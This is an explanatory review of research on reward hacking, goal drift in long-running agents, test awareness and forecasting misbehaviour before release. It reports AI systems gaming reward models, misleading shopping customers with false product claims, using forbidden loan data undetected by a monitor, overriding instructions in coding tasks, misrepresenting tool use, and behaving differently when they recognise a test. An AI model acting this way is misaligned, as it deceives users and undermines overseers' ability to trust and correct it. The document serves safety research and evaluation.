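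Zheng and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to use a simulated online shop. It succeeded 56.8% of the time when training used only the outcome of each run, 71.5% with the best earlier step-level method, and 75.0% with their method. With a larger model, outcome-only training reached 66.1% and their method reached 79.1%, 0.6 points above the best earlier one. On unfamiliar household tasks, an earlier method did better with both models. Step-level credit clearly helped here, but the choice between step-level methods mattered much less. Their method also rescales the potential differences before training on them, so the guarantee of Ng and colleagues no longer applies.

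*AttnSR* (2026) reported better results throughout training on a set of simulated science tasks, with 29.9% fewer interactions. The benefit depended on which steps received the reward.

These methods all tie their step rewards to real outcomes. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) removed that tie and trained a small language model on competition mathematics problems using only the scores of a process reward model. With the Skywork reward model, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%. With a reward model from the Qwen family, the score reached the maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The trained model had learned to write a single sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step. This scored well because the Qwen reward model checked for the first error,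 and the sentence contained no mathematics that could be wrong.

Tiwari and colleagues reworded the Skywork-trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics, to see what the model had learned. The average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47. It had been 0.25 before training, so 43% of the gain came from style. In an earlier test, rewording ordinary solutions had barely changed the scores from a larger version of the same reward model. A check on ordinary solutions can therefore miss a weakness that can be exploited during training. The experiment is an extreme case, because the small model could solve almost none of these problems and had little room for real improvement.

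Other exploits depend on how developers combine step scores. *ScalePRM* (2025) found that models padded their solutions with extra steps when the reward included an average over steps. If four difficult steps score 0.5 each, adding twelve trivial steps that score 1 raises the average to 0.88. Under a different rule that divided by the number of steps, solutions shrank to one step. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model trained to write critiques repeated the same critique many times, which raised its process reward while its outcome reward fell.

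A more accurate judge can delay or prevent this. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two AI judges that scored answers during training. One agreed with a reference panel 76% to 82% of the time, and the other 92%. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended.

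*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes another safeguard, which is to give the step reward only when the final answer is correct. The model that wrote one empty sentence would then have received no reward. But this scheme also gives no guidance in failed runs, where Zheng and colleagues wanted to add it.

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) argues that any system using feedback from a language model should turn it into potentials or justify not doing so. Using potentials would remove the gain from padding, but only if there is also a trustworthy final reward. The experiment by Tiwari and colleagues had no other reward, so potentials would have given every solution to a problem the same total and left nothing to learn.

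Agents can exploit rewards for final results too. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives tool-using agents multi-step tasks whose scoring they can exploit. In its results, as quoted by *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 exploited the scoring 0.6% of the time, and a version with further reinforcement learning did so 13.9% of the time. This suggests that the further training caused the difference, but the comparison covers only one pair of models.

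### Feedback before and after the consequences

People often rate an AI model's advice before they know how it turned out. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains models on such ratings. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this teaches a model to give advice that sounds good but turns out badly.

In the main test, a chatbot helped simulated customers choose between three products. The chatbot could see every feature, while the customers had to ask. A larger language model played the customers and compared pairs of conversations, which provided 10,000 training examples. The true utility of a conversation was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the purchase lacked a feature the customer needed. For a suitable purchase, the utility was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

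Training the chatbot on feedback that customers gave straight after the conversation raised their average rating to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true utility fell to −0.71. At least 71% of customers must therefore have bought something unsuitable. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had the required 8K resolution, when none did.

Liang and colleagues then added simulated hindsight, so that customers learned whether their purchase met their needs before they gave feedback. The average rating fell to 0.41, but true utility rose to 0.18. The larger model also simulated these consequences. When the chatbot's own, weaker model simulated them instead, utility was still 0.12.

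They also tested a pair of trained chatbots on 200 people, half of whom used each one:

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of purchases regretted | 64% | 23% |

The early ratings could not distinguish a chatbot that usually misled people from one that usually helped them. Liang and colleagues found that these ratings were significantly correlated with true utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but not for the one trained on the early ratings.

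The paper attributes the improvement to the chatbot having less influence over the simulated consequences than over a customer's prediction. The prediction depends on what the chatbot has said, so the chatbot is rewarded for exaggerating. The simulated consequences depend on the product, and even if the simulator makes mistakes, the chatbot can't improve a product's features by describing them differently.

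The consequence here is one fact that the customer learns soon after buying. Slower consequences need longer hindsight. Liang and colleagues prove that the value still unseen after N periods can change a comparison by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

If monthly rewards range from 0 to 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the largest possible total is 10. After 12 months, unseen results could still shift the comparison by up to 2.5, and after 36 months by up to 0.2. A three-year simulation may be easy to run, but it is much harder to make accurate than a check of a television's resolution.

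### Rewarding each step by foresight

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and keeps later outcomes out of the reward. It addresses multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action lets a later one earn a high score and neither would be enough alone. For example, an agent might write easy tests and then pass them with poor code.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action to maximise

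reward now + expected later rewards

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) trains it to maximise

reward now + an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be

The agent can still learn long plans, because the overseer approves steps that seem useful for the future. But the agent gets no reward for a step that sets up a later score unless the overseer can see why the step is good.

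Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tried this on the easy-tests example. A version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. An AI judge rewarded correct tests but ignored whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, so its measured reward was high but its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. With MONA, its measured reward was lower but its code was better. The two methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the code also trained the step that wrote the tests.

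In another test, a model had to decide on loan applications without using the applicant's nationality, even though using it would have improved the model's score. With ordinary training, the model learned to use nationality anyway, and a monitor detected almost no violations. The model trained with MONA did not learn to use nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

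In a simple grid game, an agent could block a camera to score twice. Only agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block it. Adding errors to the overseer's foresight made the agent worse at the task, but even with large errors, the agent still behaved as intended at some planning length.

These settings are small, and the language-model tests have only two steps. MONA also does not prevent exploits that need only one step, such as flattery or code that contains the expected test answers. Developers therefore have to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge.

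### When outcomes or foresight make the better judge

Neither RLHS nor MONA would fix the fault that the other addresses. If customers' first impressions served as the approval in MONA, it would not stop a chatbot from misleading them, because a false claim takes only one step. In the loan test, judging by outcomes, as RLHS does, would reward the forbidden use of nationality, because it leads to better-scoring decisions.

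Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this by replacing the overseer's opinion with the result a fixed model produced from the agent's summary of the loan application. The agent again learned to pass on the nationality. They present this as a warning about hindsight feedback in general, but simulated outcomes are much safer when the agent cannot influence the facts that determine them. In the shopping test, the chatbot could influence what customers bought, but not whether a television had 8K resolution. In the loan test, the agent's own text went straight into the decision that produced the outcome.

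Judging by outcomes works best when the measure includes the harms people care about, the agent can't tamper with it, and the consequences appear during the period observed. The game of Go meets these conditions. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer judging moves by how good they looked in advance would probably have discouraged it.

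Foresight works best when an overseer can understand each step and the agent can't easily persuade the overseer to change their mind. It also suits work where an undetected exploit would do far more harm than a missed opportunity. Suppose outcome-based training produces a plan worth 100 nine times out of ten and a harmful exploit the tenth time, while foresight reliably produces a plan worth 60. Outcome-based training is better on average only if the harm from the exploit is less than 300.

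In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because they thought the systems were too weak, and the stakes too low, to justify the loss of performance. That argument applies less to an agent that works unsupervised for days with access to money or important files.

A team can try to improve an overseer's foresight with a prediction market or a group of researchers, but greater accuracy can bring back the original problem. Farquhar and colleagues point out that traders might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary, correctly predict a high score, and so lead the overseer to approve the summary. The overseer has to assess whether a plan is acceptable as well as what it will score. The team can still use outcomes from a sample of finished runs to check the overseer. But if the team retrains the overseer to approve whatever scored well,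 the agent is once again learning from outcomes.

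## What a clean early record says about alignment

Before a company lets an agent work alone for days, it usually watches the agent do shorter tasks. Suppose an agent has completed 300 one-hour runs without breaking any limit its principals set, and the company now wants to give it a 100-hour job.

If each run has a chance p of an incident, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that would produce such a record only 5% of the time, which is roughly

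upper limit = 3/n

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication in more than 30 operations. For 300 clean runs, the limit is 1% per run.

The new job lasts 100 times as long. If the hazard is constant, an hourly risk of 1% becomes 1 − 0.99^100 = 63% over the whole job. Reducing that limit to 1% would take about 30,000 clean hours. The hazard may also change during a run. Under the Weibull model from the section on runs cut off before they finish, the same 300 clean hours give these limits for a 100-hour job:

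| How the hazard changes | Upper limit over 100 hours |
|---|---|
| Falls (k = 0.6) | 15% |
| Stays constant (k = 1) | 63% |
| Rises (k = 2) | almost 100% |

The clean runs can't show which row is right, because they all stopped after an hour. An agent that always misbehaved in its second hour would have the same perfect record. Without an assumption about how the hazard changes over time, the short runs put no limit on the risk of the long job.

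Treating an upper limit on an agent's incident rate as an estimate of that rate can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a new agent has 30 clean runs, for a limit of about 10%, and an old agent has had five incidents in 300 runs, for a limit of about 3.5%. Choosing the agent with the lower limit would mean choosing the old one, even though it is the only one known to have misbehaved. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious limits can lead to this kind of mistake. It recommends starting from everything already known, which here would include the records of similar agents, and using the full range of uncertainty to make the decision.

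When a study reports zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how many patients the investigators studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for events. If a monitor notices only half of an agent's incidents, 300 apparently clean runs put the upper limit on the incident rate at 2% instead of 1%. Some harm is also discovered only later, as in the RLHS study, where customers rated a shopping chatbot highly until they learned what they had bought.

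### Changes that come with length

Agents can start to misbehave late in a run even when nobody pushes them to. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) ran two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, through simple simulations of 100 steps. In one simulation, the model had to keep two quantities close to a target of 100. At each step it chose how much to add to both quantities, and random changes then raised or lowered them.

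In one run, GPT-4o mini did this correctly for 41 steps. It then kept adding to the second quantity long after it had passed the target, and finished 227 units too high. In another run, it added larger and larger amounts and finished almost 11,000 units too high. When the task was to divide ten units per step evenly between two goals, both models tended to end up giving everything to one goal.

The models could see the penalties for these choices at every step, and the text was far from filling their context windows. They also handled a single quantity well, so they seem to have understood what a target was. One explanation Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer is that the models began copying their own recent actions instead of following the instructions.

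This is fairly direct evidence that length alone can cause misbehaviour, much as the early vending-machine agents failed after months of competent trading. How often this happens is less clear, because each model had only ten runs per simulation, some runs stayed correct throughout, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose report examples of failure instead of overall rates. Both models are also about two years old.

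Long runs also give an agent more chances to lose its instructions. Each time a summary replaces the older part of a run, it may leave out a limit the user mentioned early on. Suppose each summary preserves that limit 98% of the time and a run needs 20 summaries. The limit then has a 67% chance (0.98^20) of surviving to the end. One-hour runs that never need a summary can't reveal this problem, no matter how many an evaluator collects.

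OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that a long-running model had behaved in unwanted ways during internal use, that pre-deployment evaluations had missed this behaviour, and that the company had paused access to the model. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer.

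### Pressure from the surroundings

Most experiments on drift add something that pulls the agent away from its goal. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), an agent managed the investments of a fictional fund. Its standing instructions (the system prompt) were either to maximise profit or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news reports and emails that argued for the other goal but didn't order it to switch.

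The drift score compares each run with a run that had no such pressure. If an agent invests 80% of its budget in line with its goal when left alone and 60% under pressure, its score is 0.2. Each condition had 20 runs.

When the system prompt merely stated the goal, all four models drifted over 30 simulated quarters. Drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. Telling the agent that this was its only goal sharply reduced the drift. The score subtracts what the agent does without pressure, so it measures the effect of the pressure and not of length alone.

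In another test, the agent first pursued profit temporarily to serve its environmental goal, then had to notice that this phase was over and return to cutting emissions. All the models drifted more after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters, with no outside pressure. The models also drifted more by keeping old, polluting investments than by buying new ones, so a monitor that checked only purchases would have missed much of the drift.

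Further tests suggest that this drift probably came from the agents imitating the behaviour recorded in their context, rather than from the context's length. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they filled it with examples of the agent giving nonsense replies, drift increased with the number of examples. However, most of the correlations behind the imitation explanation were not statistically significant. If it is right, 100 hours of varied work may be safer than 20 hours spent repeating one habit that the agent later has to break.

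Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, tested pressure and length together in more realistic work. An agent completed 12 coding tasks in a row under an instruction that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security. In half of the experiments, the code contained comments supporting the other value. Each experiment had ten runs, and the tasks came in random order, so later tasks were no harder on average than earlier ones.

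With the comments present, GPT-5 mini increasingly ignored an instruction to skip repeated security checks. An AI judge that counted only deliberate violations found none at the start, but a 100% violation rate by the ninth task. Seeing no violations on the first task of ten runs would have put an upper limit of about 26% on the violation rate for that task, but would not have constrained the rate on the ninth.

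GPT-5 mini never violated an instruction to leave users' data identifiable in runs without comments, but violated it almost constantly when comments pressured it to. In one experiment, violations by GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 increased even without comments. The AI judge found no sign of intent in those violations, so they may have been ordinary mistakes. Because each task brought new comments, the experiment can't show whether violations rose under pressure because the run had gone on longer or because the agent had read more arguments.

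Most of these violations made the code safer, which many developers would welcome. But an agent that obeys its instructions for eight tasks and then overrides them is hard to predict from its first few tasks, whether or not the change makes the code safer. In one experiment, Grok Code Fast 1 instead dropped privacy protections that its instructions required.

### Habits picked up from earlier work

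Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better when they start afresh. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the investment test with models including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all of them showed almost no drift over 30 quarters.

The researchers then had each model take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally made the drift worse. Versions that reason before answering did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently kept to the original goal. The pressure continued after the takeover, but the same models had withstood it when they began with a clean history, so the difference must come mainly from the history they inherited. Every takeover followed the same GPT-4o mini run, and a different history might have had a weaker effect.

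An agent's own past actions can influence it in a similar way. Menon and colleagues let models pursue profit for 15 quarters, then changed the goal in the system prompt to lowering emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately.

A short test of obedience didn't identify the models vulnerable to drift. When the system prompt and the user gave contradictory goals, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except the two from the GPT-5 family, yet it readily inherited drift. The Gemini models usually followed the user, but they resisted drift better than Qwen3-235B in several of the longer tests. An evaluator who used the short test as a surrogate for those longer tests would have wrongly trusted Qwen3-235B over the Gemini models.

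Agents can also inherit from earlier sessions through notes. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* describes 3,680 sessions in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro summarised a technical document as a member of a four-person team. The experimenters varied four working conditions:

- The manager either accepted the work quickly or rejected it through five or six rounds without a useful explanation.
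- The team divided its pay equally or unequally.
- The manager was respectful or curt.
- Some agents learned that weak performers might be shut down and replaced.

Each agent then answered questions about its political attitudes on a scale from 1 to 7. Repeated rejection shifted the models' answers toward questioning the legitimacy of the system, by about 2% to 5% of the scale. The other conditions made no large difference. In a smaller follow-up, agents wrote notes for future sessions. Agents that read notes from a session of rejected work gave more critical answers, even though their own work was easy.

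The sessions with rejected work were also longer, so the design can't separate the effect of rejection from that of length. A third group that did five or six rounds of accepted work would have helped. The experiment also measured stated views, not conduct, and some agents wrote as if they knew they were in a study. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that hard work makes agents less reliable. It is better evidence that notes can carry a change from one session to the next, which an evaluator will miss if every test starts with empty notes.

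Changes might also build up over many rounds of new memories and retraining. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal consider whether an aligned system will eventually become misaligned this way, even if developers keep selecting agents that look aligned on the same imperfect tests. In their simulation of 10,000 agents that drifted at different speeds, developers caught the fast ones first, so the decline slowed, and as much alignment was lost between rounds 10 and 100 as between rounds 100 and 1,000. The danger is that developers never remove agents whose drift the tests can't detect.

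Clymer and his co-authors think the hypothesis is probably false for current agents. Their small experiment was inconclusive. Further training produced little drift in one model, while in another, misalignment rose and then fell.

### Opportunities that appear only late

An agent can't misuse a payment account before it has access to one. In the rule of three, n should therefore count the runs in which the agent had a real opportunity to do the harm in question. If only six of the 300 clean runs gave it access to money, the upper limit for misusing that access is 39% per run, not 1%. (The exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is better than 3/n for such small numbers.)

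In the investment test with a temporary goal, an agent may also have to pursue profit for 64 quarters before it can first fail to switch back to its original goal. Perfect conduct until then is no evidence that it will switch back. The multi-step exploits that MONA tries to prevent may likewise appear only at a later step.

An evaluator can reach a late opportunity sooner by starting runs from a saved state, as researchers do when they estimate rare successes from milestones. The saved state has to include the run's history as well as its files, because the takeover experiments show that an agent can act differently when it starts with a clean context.

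### Behaviour that depends on being tested

An agent may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured how easily OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could tell tests from ordinary use. They showed the model complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. They also had monitors search its reasoning for signs that it was thinking about testing or oversight.

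| Measure | Ordinary use | Alignment tests |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoned about the oversight process | 0.12% | 62% to 76% |
| Reasoned explicitly that this was an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 27% |

A model can more easily recognise a test when asked than notice one unprompted, and a model that notices may still behave as usual. But in the alignment tests, the monitors also judged more often that reasoning about being tested had influenced the model's decisions.

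If an agent recognises 99% of its tests and behaves well whenever it does, only about three of 300 clean tests show how it behaves when it doesn't know it is being tested. With three clean runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of misbehaviour in that situation is 63%. Running more tests that are this easy to recognise would barely lower it.

Test awareness can also make an agent look worse than it is. Menon and colleagues found signs of it in some of their records, and suggest that a model might abandon its system prompt for the latest user instruction because it thinks it is being tested on flexibility. An evaluator without evidence from real use therefore can't be sure whether test awareness made the agent look better or worse.

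### Forecasting misbehaviour before release

Williams and colleagues developed Deployment Simulation to get such evidence earlier. They take recent conversations between users and an older model, remove the last reply, and have the new model write a replacement. AI graders then measure how often the replacements contain each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the same graders examine real conversations with the new model, so anyone with access to both sets of results can check how well the first predicted the second.

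The team tested this method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, and reconstructed what the method would have predicted for earlier models.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the simulation correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common 84% of the time, counting only kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, covers only some of these kinds. On those, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the usual test 54%. The simulation's forecasts of the rates themselves had a median error of 1.5-fold. If the real rate were 10 in 100,000, an error of that size would mean a forecast of 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

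The predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A forecast that simply repeated the previous model's rates would probably also have a high correlation, because some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others in every model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat that forecast on 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. It did better where rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, beating the forecast on 8 of 11 kinds, but nobody knows before release which rates will change that much.

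The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, a 21-fold difference. Williams and colleagues traced most of their biggest errors to differences between the simulated and the real software. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They also found that auditing simulated conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

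The method largely avoids the problem of test awareness. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. But OpenAI doesn't expect to measure misbehaviour that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. If it doesn't appear, the rule of three gives an upper limit on its rate of three in a million, which is 30 times the true rate.

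The simulation's main weakness for long work is that it replaces one reply at a time. The new model continues from a history the older model wrote, much like the agents that took over the fictional fund, so the method can't show habits the new model would develop by reading its own earlier work. In early trials, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts, but those forecasts were for chat, where runs are short.

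OpenAI has begun to extend the method to coding agents, using about 120,000 records of its employees' sessions. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, so another AI model simulates the tools' responses. When the simulator had access to the original code and examples of past responses, a model asked to choose between a real and a simulated continuation picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This shows that the simulation is realistic, but researchers still need to check its forecasts against what agents do after release.

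Outside auditors seldom have access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, but the estimates were still useful for distinguishing common misbehaviour from rare.

### What early conduct can reveal

Some agents hold their goals for a long time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best performer in the original investment tests, never drifted through its purchases in 240 runs with a temporary goal, even when it pursued that goal for more than 90,000 tokens. By the rule of three, the risk of such drift is at most 1.25% per run, but this bound applies only to runs of that kind. The same model had a drift score above 0.9 when its system prompt stated the profit goal less forcefully and messages argued against it. A clean record is good evidence about a setting the agent has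 already worked in, but much weaker evidence about a new one.

Bad conduct early on can be more informative than good conduct. Suppose nine out of ten candidate agents have an incident in 0.1% of their working hours and the tenth in 5%. A company picks one at random and tries it for 20 hours. If the company sees an incident, the chance that it has the dangerous agent rises from 10% to 78%. If it sees none, the chance falls only to 4%, because even the dangerous agent has a 36% chance of a clean trial. A trial that is too short to approve an agent can therefore still be a reasonable way to reject some.

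An agent may also recover from an alarming step. In a second simulation by Menon and colleagues, agents had to order an emergency room queue by whether patients had insurance, while under pressure from messages and patient deaths to put the sickest first. When newer models took over from a GPT-4o mini agent under this pressure, all but Qwen3-235B largely returned to the assigned rule. The task was simpler than managing investments, which may explain the difference.

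Whether an agent's recovery shows up depends on the measure. Suppose an agent invests its whole budget against its goal for two quarters and then correctly for eight, investing the same amount each quarter. A running total gives a drift score of 0.2, while a score based on the latest quarter gives zero. The latest-quarter score is better for predicting what the agent will do next, but the running total is better for judging the damage. The damage matters more if the agent spent those two quarters deleting files instead of buying shares.

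Longer tests can close part of the gap between trial and deployment. Drug regulators face a similar problem with medicines that people take for years. The European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995) notes that most side effects first appear within a few months, but some may appear or get worse only after six. The agency therefore asks for 300 to 600 patients treated for six months and at least 100 treated for a year. If none of those 100 has a serious reaction, the true rate over a year is probably no more than 3%. Treating 1,200 patients for one month would provide the same total exposure as treating 100 for a year but miss any harm that begins in the seventh month.

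The company with the 100-hour job could make the same trade. Three clean runs of 100 hours take as much agent time as 300 clean runs of one hour, and give the same upper limit of 63% for the job. But the long runs include the later hours, so their limit requires no assumption about how the hazard changes. Lowering that limit to 3% would take about 100 clean full-length runs. These could run side by side and finish in just over four days, but the test would have to give the agents the same tools, interruptions and inherited notes as the real job.
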